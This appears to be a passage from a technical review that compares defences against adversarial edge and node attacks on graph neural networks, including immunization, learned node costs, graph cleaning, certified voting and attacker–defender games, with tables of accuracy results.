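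Which budget is more realistic depends on what limits the attacker. If each false link takes a fixed amount of money or effort, the attacker can't add more of them to a hub than to any other node. If the main limit is the risk of detection, a larger allowance for hubs makes sense, because 20 new links are easier to notice on an account that had five than on one that had a thousand.

### What RisKeeper's costs suggest

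Liao and colleagues looked for vulnerable structures larger than a single node. They used the costs RisKeeper had learned to calculate the average node cost in each type of graphlet. A graphlet is a small connected subgraph, and theirs had two to four nodes. They then rescaled the averages within each graph to range from 0 to 1. RisKeeper gives higher costs to nodes it treats as vulnerable, so they interpreted a high value as a sign of vulnerability.

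The table shows five of the nine graphlets. A 3-star is one node joined to three others that have no edges between them, and a 4-cycle is a ring of four nodes. A tailed triangle is a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner, and a 4-clique is four nodes all joined to each other.

| Rescaled average cost | Cora | Citeseer | Amazon Computers | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-star | 1.000 | 0.723 | 0.232 | 1.000 |
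| 4-cycle | 0.954 | 0.400 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| Tailed triangle | 0.718 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.949 |
| Triangle | 0.000 | 0.636 | 0.917 | 0.628 |
| 4-clique | 0.142 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Liao and colleagues recommend paying more attention to 3-stars, 4-cycles and tailed triangles, which have the highest averages across the four graphs. They describe triangles and 4-cliques as generally the most robust and suggest that managers with few resources could give these lower priority.

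That advice would be nearly backwards on Amazon Computers. The 4-clique has the highest cost of all nine graphlets there, although it has the lowest on Citeseer and Amazon Photo and nearly the lowest on Cora. The 3-star has the second-lowest cost there, although it has the highest on Cora and Amazon Photo. Knowing the kind of network doesn't help much either, because Amazon Computers and Amazon Photo are both graphs of products that customers buy together. Defenders would have to learn the costs on their own graph before knowing which structures to protect, which removes the main advantage of a simple rule.

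The rescaling also hides how large the differences in cost are. Values of 0 and 1 could represent a wide gap or a trivial one. A trivial gap is quite possible, since RisKeeper's budget was large enough to give almost every node the maximum cost.

The 3-star result doesn't show whether to protect hubs or low-degree nodes, because a 3-star can contain both. A node with 99 neighbours that are not joined to each other is the centre of 156,849 3-stars, while a node with three such neighbours is the centre of only one. If the average counts every occurrence, it mostly describes hubs and their neighbours, without showing which of the two had the high costs. RisKeeper also raises the cost of both ends of every edge that the simulated attack uses, so the costs don't distinguish the nodes that the attack harms from the nodes it uses to harm them.

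### When the simulated attack wastes its budget

A defender who uses a simulated attack to decide which nodes to protect may copy that attack's mistakes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, identified one such mistake in the standard gradient attacks of the time. These attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a node's original predicted class. The gradient of this loss is weighted by $1/p$, so a node with $p = 0.1$ has four times the weight of a node with $p = 0.4$. As a result, the attack keeps targeting nodes whose predictions it has already changed.

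In their two-class example, deleting an edge lowers one node's $p$ from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves another node's at 0.6. The first node's prediction is now wrong, so the attacker should move on to the second. But the first node has a weight of 5 and the second about 1.7, so the attack is likely to continue with the first.

Their method, GraD, lowers $p$ directly, which removes the extra weight. In poisoning tests that changed 5% of edges, it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 71.4% on Cora and 55.8% on Citeseer, compared with 75.8% and 60.4% for the best earlier attack they tested, a version of metattack. The gain was smaller on Cora-ML, at 1.2 points, and GraD did slightly worse on one of the eight combinations of graph and model that differed more from the surrogate.

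RisKeeper's simulated attack also uses cross-entropy, so Liao and colleagues may have assigned extra cost to nodes that were already misclassified, which protection can no longer help much. Replacing the loss with GraD's would be a simple test of this, and it might also change the graphlet rankings.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* describes GraD's finding as a "degree bias" and offers its own theorem as an explanation. But Liu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its prediction for each node, not the node's degree. Confidence and degree may be related, since the model has less information about a node with few neighbours, but their experiments don't establish this.

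The distinction matters because a defender could choose which nodes to protect directly by confidence. Once GraD had removed the extra weight, nodes with medium confidence produced the largest gradients. Ngo and colleagues likewise found that correctly classified nodes with small margins were easy to flip. Protecting nodes with a small but positive margin would avoid using protection on nodes that are already misclassified or hard to flip. This requires a trained model but no simulated attack, so it would still take fairly little compute. Like the low-degree rule, it would find easy targets but could miss the intermediaries.

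### An experiment to decide between the rules

None of these studies compared protecting low-degree nodes with protecting hubs against the same attacker. A suitable experiment would use several rules to choose which nodes to lock, with the same graph and number of locks for each. The rules would include lowest degree, highest degree, highest betweenness and smallest positive margin, with random selection as a baseline and AdvImmune-Node as a demanding comparison. The attacker would know which nodes were locked and plan a new attack for each allocation.

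The experiment should mainly vary the attacker's budget. One version would allow the same number of changes at every node, and another would allow more at nodes with more edges, with the same total in both. If protecting low-degree nodes worked better in the first version and protecting hubs worked better in the second, the disagreement would come mostly from different assumptions about what attackers can do. If protecting hubs worked better in both, it would be a mistake to infer from the benchmark that easy targets are the best nodes to protect.

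The results should count protected and unprotected nodes separately, because locking an easy target may save only that node, while locking a hub should mostly benefit its neighbours. The experiment should also compare targeted attacks with attacks on overall accuracy, and the defender should not know the targets in advance. π-PPNP would give exact worst cases, and repeating the test on a GCN with strong adaptive attacks would show whether the ranking depends on how the model weights hubs. Running the test on a graph such as Squirrel would show whether degree still matters when neighbours often belong to different classes.

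Every node lock covers the same number of possible pairs, but a popular account gains and loses far more legitimate links than a quiet one. If staff have to review each change by hand, locking one hub could take as much work as locking dozens of low-degree nodes. The experiment should therefore compare the rules at equal review effort as well as at equal numbers of locks.

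## Whether to harden the model instead of protecting the graph

Immunization and cost allocation both require control over who can add or remove edges, and many defenders don't have it. Nobody can stop a researcher from citing a paper, and a bank can't lock the payments between accounts at two other banks. But anyone who runs a GNN can choose how to train it and which edges it should ignore, even when the graph comes from somebody else. This is the best reason to harden the model or clean the graph instead.

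A hardened model also applies the same rules to every edge, including the edges of nodes that join later, so the defender doesn't have to predict which nodes an attacker will use. Legitimate users keep their connections even if the model ignores those edges. Cleaning can help even after an attack has begun, whereas locking a pair of nodes that already has a false edge keeps that edge in place. The main drawback is that these defences often lower accuracy on an unattacked graph, which immunization avoids.

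### Four ways to harden a model

Robust training makes the model learn from worst-case margins instead of its scores on the unmodified graph. Tao and colleagues tested two versions, RCE and CEM. On the unattacked Cora-ML graph, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 77.5% with RCE and to 80.2% with CEM. Under metattack, both versions did worse than the ordinary model on all three graphs in the study.

GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik introduced in 2020, reduces the influence of suspicious edges. It gives higher weights to edges between similar nodes and prunes edges between unrelated ones. In the opening example, two false neighbours scoring −2 lowered the target's mean to −0.2. If the model gives each false edge a weight of 0.25 and everything else a weight of 1, the mean becomes

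$$\frac{3 - 0.25 \times 4}{3 + 0.25 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3.5} \approx +0.57.$$

The prediction flips only if the false edges have weights above 0.75. An attacker could look for false neighbours that resemble the target, but those nodes often belong to the target's own class and do less harm.

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, remove suspicious edges before training. Their method, KCES, first averages each node's features with its neighbours' and sorts the nodes into groups with similar averages. These groups stand in for the unknown classes. KCES then calculates how poorly the groups fit the graph:

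$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2}{N}\, y^{\top} H^{-1} y, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}\,(\pi - \arccos s_{ij})}{2\pi}.$$

Here $y$ holds a number for each node's group, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the averaged features of nodes $i$ and $j$. Graph kernel complexity (GKC) is high when nodes with similar averaged features belong to different groups. For two nodes with $y = (1, -1)$, it is 4 if their similarity is 0 and about 11 if their similarity is 0.8. A false edge between two groups mixes their features, which can raise this similarity and therefore GKC. Jia and colleagues prove that a similar quantity, calculated with the true classes, appears in an upper bound on the test error of a simplified GNN.

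KCES scores each edge by the absolute change in GKC when that edge alone is removed. It deletes the edges with the highest scores and chooses how many to delete, between 10% and 90%, by checking accuracy on a separate set of labelled nodes. The table gives accuracy when metattack could change up to 25% of edges. GNN-Jaccard, an older pruning method, removes edges between nodes with few features in common.

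| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 53.1% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| GNNGuard | 70.8% | 64.8% | 83.4% |
| GNN-Jaccard | 75.3% | 70.1% | 84.2% |
| KCES | 83.0% | 71.9% | 86.5% |
| KCES, no attack | 84.0% | 73.0% | 86.2% |

KCES recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and it didn't reduce accuracy on these graphs without an attack. It is also fast. Cleaning PubMed and training a GCN took 6.4 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for training alone. On the much larger OGB-arXiv graph, KCES kept 58.6% accuracy under an attack with a 10% budget, compared with 69.3% without an attack.

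*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, a 2025 conference paper by Li, Pang and colleagues, describes PGNNCert, a method whose robustness is guaranteed rather than measured. It uses a fixed rule to divide the edges among 50 subgraphs, trains a separate classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. Each edge belongs to one subgraph, so changing an edge can affect at most one classifier. Suppose 40 classifiers vote for the correct class and 8 for its closest rival. Each altered classifier can narrow that lead by at most two votes, so an attacker must change at least 16 edges even to force a tie.

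A unanimous vote of 50 classifiers withstands up to 25 changes. A second version puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. An injected node can then affect only one classifier, however many edges it has, but changing an edge between existing nodes can affect two. A unanimous vote in this version therefore withstands up to 25 injected nodes or 12 edge changes.

Unlike the AdvImmune certificates, this guarantee covers poisoning and works with any GNN. It lowers accuracy somewhat and requires the defender to train 50 models instead of one, although the defender can train them in parallel. On Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy fell from 73% to 68%. With 60 subgraphs, 58.8% of test nodes were correctly classified and certified against 25 changes. But 25 changes amount to only about 0.3% of Cora-ML's edges, far fewer than metattack makes in most tests.

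### Protection and hardened models under the same attacks

Tao and colleagues tested immunization and several model-side defences on the same graphs. The table gives accuracy on Citeseer. The worst-case graph comes from the surrogate attack that AdvImmune uses to choose which node pairs to protect. Metattack could alter up to 20% of edges.

| | No attack | Worst-case graph | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|
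| No defence | 74.6% | 66.6% | 64.2% |
| Robust training (RCE) | 72.5% | 70.5% | 59.6% |
| GNNGuard | 73.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| AdvImmune-Edge, 5% of pairs | 74.6% | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| AdvImmune-Node, 5% of nodes | 74.6% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

AdvImmune-Edge undoes all the damage from the worst-case graph, but under metattack it does worse than no defence. Locks only reduce the attacker's options, so they can't make an optimal attack more damaging. The drop therefore suggests that metattack's search doesn't find the best attack, or that some locks cancelled changes that happened to help the model.

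The budgets help explain why the locks did so little against metattack. The calculated attack's local budget ruled out changes to most nodes' outgoing edges, but metattack had only a limit for the whole graph, so it could change edges at those nodes. The certificate is still valid for the attacker it describes, but a defender who assumes the wrong kind of budget can lock many pairs without gaining any protection.

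Hardened models can have the same problem. RCE also trains against the worst-case graph, and it gained 3.9 points on that graph but lost 4.6 under metattack. GNNGuard gained 7.7 points under metattack but lost 2.5 on the worst-case graph. Its similarity rule seems to have caught metattack's edges but not the edges that do the most harm in a PageRank model.

AdvImmune-Node is the only defence in the table that clearly helped against both attacks. Under metattack, it beat GNNGuard by 0.6 points on Citeseer and 4.1 on Reddit, and trailed it by 0.6 on Cora-ML. The results include no measure of variation, so the two smaller gaps may be due to chance. On the citation graphs, a defender who couldn't protect any of the graph would have done about as well under metattack with GNNGuard.

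The injected-node tests show a similar split. AdvImmune-Node kept all targets correct against PGD and TDGIA, whereas GNNGuard kept only 72% to 84% correct on Cora-ML and Reddit. Against G-NIA on Cora-ML, GNNGuard kept 94% correct, compared with 58% for AdvImmune-Node. Against G-NIA on Reddit, RobustGNN, another modified model, did best with 96%, compared with 70% for AdvImmune-Node. AdvImmune-Node caught up only when the defender had sample features from G-NIA itself.

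### Learned costs and graph cleaning

Liao and colleagues compared RisKeeper with GNN-Jaccard and SVD cleaning, which replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps the graph's broad pattern and discards fine detail. The table gives accuracy on Cora under evasion. The attacker's cost limit is the number shown multiplied by the number of edges.

| | No attack | Limit 0.08 | Limit 0.16 | Limit 0.24 |
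|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, equal costs | 81.1% | 74.6% | 70.3% | 65.9% |
| GNN-Jaccard, equal costs | 78.9% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| SVD cleaning, equal costs | 76.5% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 70.6% |
| RisKeeper (GCN, learned costs) | 81.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 68.0% |

RisKeeper beats cleaning at the lowest limit partly because cleaning lowers accuracy even without an attack. RisKeeper's accuracy there is 79.5%, higher than either cleaning method achieved on the unattacked graph, so both would have lost even if the attack had done nothing. At the highest limit, cleaning prevents a larger drop in accuracy than it causes. SVD cleaning falls only 5.9 points from its unattacked accuracy, while RisKeeper falls 13.1.

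The pattern is stronger under poisoning. At the highest limit, at least one other method beat RisKeeper on each of the four graphs. On the two Amazon graphs, that method was an ordinary GCN with equal costs, so learning how to allocate the costs seems to have made the results slightly worse. The larger the attacks a defender expects, the more reason there is to clean the graph instead of using RisKeeper.

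### Whether the comparisons are fair

In both studies, the rival defences face a less restricted attacker than the protected graph does. AdvImmune makes some changes impossible, while the model-side defences in the same tables get no locks. Restricting the attacker is the purpose of protection, so this difference is legitimate, but the comparison ignores the cost of hundreds of thousands of locks. A fair test would compare the defences at equal expense, which would require an estimate of what a lock costs.

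Liao and colleagues come closer by giving every competing method the same total node cost as RisKeeper. But those methods always use equal node costs, so the experiment changes both the model and the allocation. It doesn't test a cleaned graph with learned costs. If that combination beat both RisKeeper and cleaning with equal costs, defenders wouldn't have to choose between cleaning and learned costs.

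In other ways, these tests favour the rival defences, because none of the attacks was designed to get around GNNGuard, GNN-Jaccard or SVD cleaning. Tao and colleagues planned their modification attacks on an undefended π-PPNP, and Liao and colleagues planned theirs on an ordinary GCN. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose edges that it would keep.

The same doubt applies to immunization under metattack, because Tao and colleagues don't report whether metattack took the locked pairs into account when choosing its changes. On Citeseer, a budget of 20% of edges is about 730 changes. Protecting 5% of nodes locks 9.75% of pairs, so it would block about 70 of those changes if they were spread at random, and more if they were concentrated on the same central nodes. An attacker who knew about the locks could make those changes elsewhere, which the AdvImmune certificates already allow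 for.

### How hardened models fare against informed attackers

Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, showed that defences protect a model much less when the attacker knows how they work. They designed an adaptive attack for each of seven of the most popular defences of the time, which covered changes to the graph, the architecture and the training. Accuracy fell well below its level under standard attacks, whether the attack targeted single nodes or the whole graph. Most of the defences did little or no better than an undefended model, and some did worse than an ordinary GCN.

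SVD cleaning did especially badly against adaptive attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 24% and 9% in two of the tests on Cora-ML. It may therefore have beaten RisKeeper at the highest cost limit mainly because the attack used there ignored the cleaning step.

Newer defences still need this kind of test. The attacks in the main KCES experiments don't take KCES into account, and an attacker might be able to exploit its scoring rule. KCES scores each edge by removing it alone. If two false edges do the same harm, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both could get low scores. The experiments don't show whether this would work on a real graph.

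The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues gives the broadest recent ranking of defences. On the three citation graphs, where edges mostly join nodes of the same class, GNNGuard came first and GRAND second. With one edge change per target, attacks flipped an average of 5.0% of GNNGuard's predictions under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning, compared with about 28% for undefended models.

The average defence did much worse. With five changes, attacks flipped about 41% of targets on defended models, compared with 52% on undefended ones. The choice of defence therefore matters a great deal, and results from one experiment may not carry over to another. In the KCES experiments, for example, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora under a targeted attack only from 57.8% to 62.7%.

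The ranking also changes with the type of graph. On Squirrel and Chameleon, whose edges often join nodes of different classes, a model called RUNG did best. Its misclassification rate was around 2% under most evasion attacks that made one change to the graph. GNNGuard removed every edge in Chameleon, so no structural attack could change its predictions and its misclassification rate was zero. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly, so this rate doesn't include any accuracy lost by removing the edges.

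These rankings mostly apply to attackers who don't know the defence. One attack in the benchmark optimizes its changes against the defended model, and this made only a marginal difference. But Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence's mechanism. A deliberately naive attack was the most effective in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models. This suggests that more sophisticated attacks lose much of their advantage when they are optimized against a different model from the one they attack, so the benchmark may be an easy test for a defence.

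PGNNCert is less vulnerable to an informed attacker because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, as long as the number of changes stays within the certified limit. Beyond that limit, the only evidence is again from tests against particular attacks. When metattack made 40 changes to Cora-ML, PGNNCert's accuracy was 66.1%.

### Whether a real system can enforce protection

A platform can enforce a lock by stopping users from making a connection, or by letting them make it and hiding the change from the model. Blocking the connection affects users directly and requires control over the service. Hiding the change requires control only over the copy of the graph the model receives, so an operator who gets the graph from elsewhere could also do it, provided the protected part was clean to begin with.

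Hiding a change from the classifier has the same effect on it as blocking the change, so this kind of immunization resembles graph cleaning. KCES evaluates an edge after it appears, while an AdvImmune lock rules out changes to certain node pairs in advance, whoever makes them. Hiding changes spares legitimate users delays and refusals, but the graph the model uses gradually goes out of date.

The graphs in the immunization tests don't change over time. On a growing graph, locking 5% of nodes would exclude about one in ten new legitimate edges if those edges were spread evenly over all pairs. The true share would probably be higher, because AdvImmune-Node tends to select central nodes, which usually attract more connections. Pruning also discards legitimate edges, and KCES always removes at least 10%, but pruning can be rerun every time the graph changes.

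Cost allocation is easier to enforce where the defender runs the accounts or devices, since firewalls and multi-factor authentication are already common. But these measures also slow down legitimate users. For example, a firewall that admits only trusted addresses blocks a new employee's laptop until somebody adds it to the list. RisKeeper charges the defender for each unit of cost imposed on the attacker, but doesn't account for the inconvenience to legitimate users. It could therefore give a popular shop and a dormant account the same protection, even though protecting the shop would inconvenience thousands of people a day and protecting the account would inconvenience nobody.

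Full locks therefore seem most suitable for parts of a graph where legitimate changes are rare, such as the recorded relations between a lender's long-standing customers. A hardened model has a clear advantage when the service exists to create new connections.

### Using both

A defender can protect part of the graph and harden the model as well. Jia and colleagues found that running KCES before six other models, most of them defences, generally improved or maintained their accuracy on Cora. Guardian nodes also worked alongside a cleaning method. These results suggest that different defences can catch different edges, but neither experiment includes locks or learned costs.

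Cleaning should come before locking, so that the locks don't preserve edges an attacker has already added. The defender also has to choose the locks for the hardened model, not the original one. AdvImmune-Edge often protects edges between dissimilar nodes, which GNNGuard and GNN-Jaccard down-weight or remove. A defender who simply added GNNGuard or GNN-Jaccard to AdvImmune-Edge might waste locks on edges that the model would then ignore.

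Robust training would be the easiest defense to combine with immunization. RCE and CEM change the weights of π-PPNP but not its structure, so the AdvImmune certificate would still apply after training. The defender could train the model first and then use immunization to protect the nodes that remain vulnerable. GNNGuard changes how messages spread through the graph, so combining it with immunization would require a new certificate.

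PGNNCert could gain from cost allocation, because its guarantee depends on how many changes the attacker can make. With equal costs, the attacker in the RisKeeper tests on Cora could make roughly 200 changes. To limit the attacker to 25, the defender would have to raise the cost of every change about eightfold. Because the guarantee counts all edge changes equally, the attacker would choose those with the lowest cost. Equal costs would then be the best allocation, since raising some nodes' costs by lowering others' would only reduce the cost of some changes.

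## Who moves first and what each side can see

Hardened models did much worse against attackers who knew how the models worked. The value of protection also depends on what the attacker knows and on which side commits first. Suppose a defender has one guard for two accounts, worth 3 and 1. The attacker can attack one account and succeeds unless the guard is protecting it.

If the defender places the guard first and the attacker can see it, the defender should guard the account worth 3. The attacker then takes the other account, and the defender loses 1. If the attacker commits first and the defender sees the attack in time, the defender guards the account under attack and loses nothing. Each side has the same resources in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the order of moves and what the second side can see.

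### The defender as leader

In both immunization and cost allocation, the defender moves first, as a Stackelberg leader, and the attacker plans with full knowledge of the locks or costs.

When the protection is fixed, it is cautious to assume that the attacker knows what is protected, because an attacker without that knowledge can do no more damage and may waste part of the budget on blocked changes.

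A leader has to anticipate the attacker's response. AdvImmune-Node does this by recalculating the attack when it evaluates a candidate. RisKeeper's formula also describes a leader, but its training adjusts the costs against a fixed attack, which is closer to two players taking turns to react.

Earlier work used the same order of moves with a defender who chooses a classifier's parameters instead of protecting the graph. Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, studied associative Markov networks, which classify all the nodes together and favour giving linked nodes the same class. The defender chooses the weights $w$, and the attacker then adds or deletes edges at test time:

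$$\min_{w}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\,\max_{y,\,e}\Big[\Delta(\hat y,y)-\big(S_w(\hat y,e)-S_w(y,e)\big)\Big].$$

$S_w(y,e)$ is the model's score for assigning the classes $y$ on a graph with edges $e$. The correct classes are $\hat y$, and $\Delta$ counts the nodes that $y$ gets wrong. The inner maximum is reached by an attack under which a badly wrong assignment scores well compared with the correct one. The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

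Zhou and Vorobeychik allow fractional edge changes, as RisKeeper does. They also allow fractional class assignments, which turns the attacker's problem into a linear program. Every linear maximization has a matching minimization with the same optimal value, so they can replace the attacker's maximization with a minimization and solve the attacker's and defender's problems together as one convex problem. The fractional attacker has more options than the real one, so the result is an upper bound on the defender's true objective.

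In their experiments, the robust network withstood structural attacks much better than a GCN and was nearly as accurate on unaltered data. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) had already used a convex program of this kind against attackers who change node attributes instead of edges.

Zhou and Vorobeychik's method works with any linear limit on the attacker's changes, and a lock on an edge is one such limit. They did not choose any locks, but a defender could use their method to train the weights for a given set of locks. Extending it to a GCN would be harder, because the method requires a score that is a simple sum over nodes and edges.

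### An attacker who moves first

*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reverses the order. Its game, CD-GAME, concerns community detection, which divides a graph into groups with more edges inside them than between them. The attacker wants to hide a set of nodes, such as the accounts in a money-laundering ring, by scattering them among different communities.

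The attacker moves first by adding or deleting a limited number of edges near these target nodes. The aim is to widen the smallest difference between any two targets' community assignments, as calculated by a surrogate model built on a GCN. The defender then receives the altered graph, without a list of the changes, and adds or deletes edges to minimize the Rayleigh quotient:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\hat A_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

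Here $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix the defender is editing, and $x_i$ is a number describing node $i$. The quotient is high when many edges join dissimilar nodes. Niu and colleagues expect the defender to delete such edges and add edges between similar nodes. But a squared difference is never negative, so adding an edge can't lower the quotient when the $x_i$ are fixed. A defender who followed the formula exactly would have no reason to add edges unless required to use the whole budget.

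The game is not zero-sum, so the attacker can look for changes that disrupt the communities without raising the quotient much.

Niu and colleagues prove that the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium. For any attack, the defender has finitely many possible edits, so at least one is best. If several tie, the attacker assumes the defender will choose the one that weakens the attack most. The attacker also has finitely many attacks, so at least one gives the attacker the best result after the defender responds.

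The proof relies only on these sets of moves being finite, so it would work for any other finite game. It doesn't show that the algorithm finds the equilibrium. The algorithm gives each possible edge change a continuous score and adjusts the attacker's scores with a gradient that includes the defender's predicted response. Computing this gradient requires smooth objectives, which the finite sets in the theorem don't provide.

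The abstract describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem establishes only a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the two-account game, if the defender leads, guarding the account worth 3 and losing the other is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the defender would prefer to move the guard once the attacker has chosen the other account. That game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices, since one side always wants to switch.

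The experiments cover six graphs, and the table gives results for four of them. It reports how well the targets blend in with other nodes, with higher values being better for the attacker. DBLP here is a graph of 5,304 authors linked by co-authorship.

| How well the targets are hidden | DBLP | Cora | Citeseer | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.1% | 53.6% | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| Attack, no defence | 44.9% | 64.5% | 63.7% | 56.6% |
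| Attack that ignores the defence | 35.7% | 55.7% | 60.0% | 47.1% |
| Attack that anticipates the defence | 41.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% | 52.1% |

Across all six graphs, the attacker who anticipated the defence kept 64% to 88% of the undefended attack's effect on this measure, while the attacker who ignored it kept 12% to 41%. On a second measure, which rewards spreading the targets over more communities, the attacker who anticipated the defence kept 38% to 65% and the one who ignored it kept at most 12%.

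In an example from the DBLP graph, the target is the node for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An attacker who ignores the defence deletes one influential edge, and the defender restores it. An attacker who anticipates the defence adds one edge and deletes another, choosing less similar nodes, and the defender's edit doesn't undo either change.

These results measure the value of knowing the defender's cleaning rule, as adaptive attacks on hardened models do. They don't measure the effect of moving first, because the attacker moves first in both cases. If choosing the rule counts as a move, then the defender moves first in both cases, because it commits to the rule before the attack. CD-GAME is a useful model of cleaning a graph after an attack, but it gives the defender no protection to allocate beforehand.

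### Keeping the choice hidden

In the two-account game, a defender who moves first can reduce the average loss below 1 by choosing the guard's position at random and keeping it secret. Suppose the guard is at the account worth 3 with probability $p$. An attack on that account costs the defender $3(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on the other costs $p$. The two are equal when

$$3(1-p)=p, \qquad p=\tfrac34.$$

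Either attack then costs the defender ¾ on average. The attacker can't do better, even with full knowledge of the probabilities.

This works only if the attacker can't see the guard's actual position before acting. An attacker who can see it always takes the unguarded account, so the defender loses 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4. The average loss is 1.5, which is worse than the 1 lost with a fixed guard.

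In equilibrium, the attacker targets the account worth 1 three quarters of the time, because the defender usually guards the other one. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025), on general cyber defence, reports a similar pattern. Across 1,000 simulated two-node games, the defender favoured the more valuable node 57% of the time on average, and the attacker favoured the less valuable one 58% of the time.

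John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) applies this theorem to a general security game on a graph. The theorem would also apply to immunization with randomly chosen locks, because a graph has finitely many node pairs. It does not directly cover RisKeeper, whose costs can take any value in a range.

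For immunization, the randomized version of the defender's problem would be

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\min_{A'}\;\sum_{P}\sigma(P)\,U(A+A'\circ M_P).$$

The defender chooses each protection $P$ with probability $\sigma(P)$, and $M_P$ is its mask. $A'$ again records the attacker's changes, and $U$ measures how well the classifier does. The attacker must choose one set of changes before learning which mask will cancel some of them.

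Suppose a target and its two neighbours each score +1, and two hostile nodes each score −4. One false edge between the target and a hostile node lowers the mean to $(3-4)/4=-0.25$ and flips the prediction. The defender can lock one pair of nodes, and the attacker can add one edge. If the lock is fixed and visible, the attacker uses the other hostile node and always succeeds. If the defender locks one of the two target–hostile pairs at random and the attacker can't see which, the attack succeeds half the time.

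Random locks no longer help if the attacker can add two edges. The attacker adds both, the lock blocks one, and the other still flips the prediction. An attacker with a large enough budget can succeed wherever the locks are, without knowing their locations.

Keeping the locks secret could also be difficult. If a platform refuses a connection, the attacker learns that the pair is locked and can try another. The platform could accept the connection and hide it from the model, but an attacker who can query the model may notice that the prediction hasn't changed. It would be safer to choose the locks after the attack, because the attacker can't see a choice that the operator hasn't made yet. For example, an operator with a trusted copy of the graph could reverse recent changes at randomly chosen nodes each time the model runs.

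However, each new draw gives the attacker another chance. If a false edge has an independent 50% chance of getting through each day, the chance that it gets through at least once in three days is 87.5%. That could be enough for a fraudster who needs only one payment approved. Under random protection, a prediction is certifiably robust only if it withstands every permitted attack under every possible draw.

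### Games borrowed from network security

Three allocation games from general network security could help with GNNs, although none of them models an attack on a GNN. *Mitigating Cascading Effects in Large Adversarial Graph Environments* (Cunningham and Tucker, 2024) covers failures that spread through infrastructure. *Stackelberg Security Games with Contagious Attacks on a Network* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that reach nearby nodes. *The Critical Node Game* (Dragotto, Boukhtouta and colleagues, 2023) models attacks on cloud networks.

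| Model | Order of moves | What each side sees | Defender's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunization | Defender, then attacker | Attacker sees the locks | Pairs or nodes to lock | Sum of worst-case margins |
| RisKeeper | Defender, then attacker | Attacker sees the costs | A cost for each node | Classification loss minus a penalty for attack spending |
| Robust Markov network | Defender, then attacker | Attacker sees the weights | Model weights | Wrong answers' advantage over the correct one |
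| CD-GAME | Attacker, then defender | Defender sees the altered graph | Edges to add or delete | A different objective for each side |
| Cascading failures | Simultaneous | Neither sees the other's choice | Two nodes, possibly at random | Share of nodes that fail |
| Contagious attacks | Defender, attacker, defender | Each side sees earlier moves | Resources for nodes, then transfers | Total value of undefended nodes the attack reaches |
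| Critical Node Game | Simultaneous | Neither sees the other's choice | A set of nodes | Sum of node payoffs, different for each side |

In the cascading-failure game, the attacker and defender each pick two nodes. An attacked node fails unless the defender picked it too, and failures then spread. In one version, a node fails once a certain share of its neighbours has failed. The game is zero-sum and allows mixed strategies. Cunningham and Tucker train a GNN to predict which nodes will fail, because simulating every combination of choices would take too long on a large graph. The GNN is used to solve the game and is not itself under attack.

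The most useful feature for GNN protection is that the payoff depends on the whole set of attacked nodes, so the model can capture attacks that are more damaging in combination. A defended node can also fail later through its neighbours, just as an immune node in a GNN can still be misclassified because of changes around it. However, an extra edge in a GNN can partly cancel the effect of another, while an extra failure in the threshold version can never reduce the total damage.

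The results give only modest support for scaling this approach up. On 25-node graphs, the method's exploitability (how much opponents could gain by responding optimally to its strategies) was 0.0056, compared with 0.111 for a simpler method that mixes random choices with a fixed ranking. On 1,000-node graphs, the figures were much closer, at 0.0051 and 0.0059. These tests used learned opponents, so a better opponent might gain more.

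In the contagious-attack game, the defender distributes resources, the attacker picks a node, and the defender can then move resources between neighbours. The attack reaches every node within $k$ edges of that node, and the defender loses the value of each reached node that lacks enough resources. Bai and colleagues rule out random allocations because they treat the allocation as public.

Their example has 10 million masks to distribute among cities before an outbreak. If the disease doesn't spread between cities, the best plan is to protect the most populous ones. If it spreads to neighbouring cities, the best plan protects Toronto, Chicago, Houston, San Diego and Miami but leaves New York unprotected. A GNN defender has a similar reason to look beyond the most valuable accounts, since an altered edge can affect predictions several edges away. In practice, the second move could be to reassign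 a platform's reviewers to accounts near suspicious activity it has detected, although this would leave fewer reviewers for other accounts.

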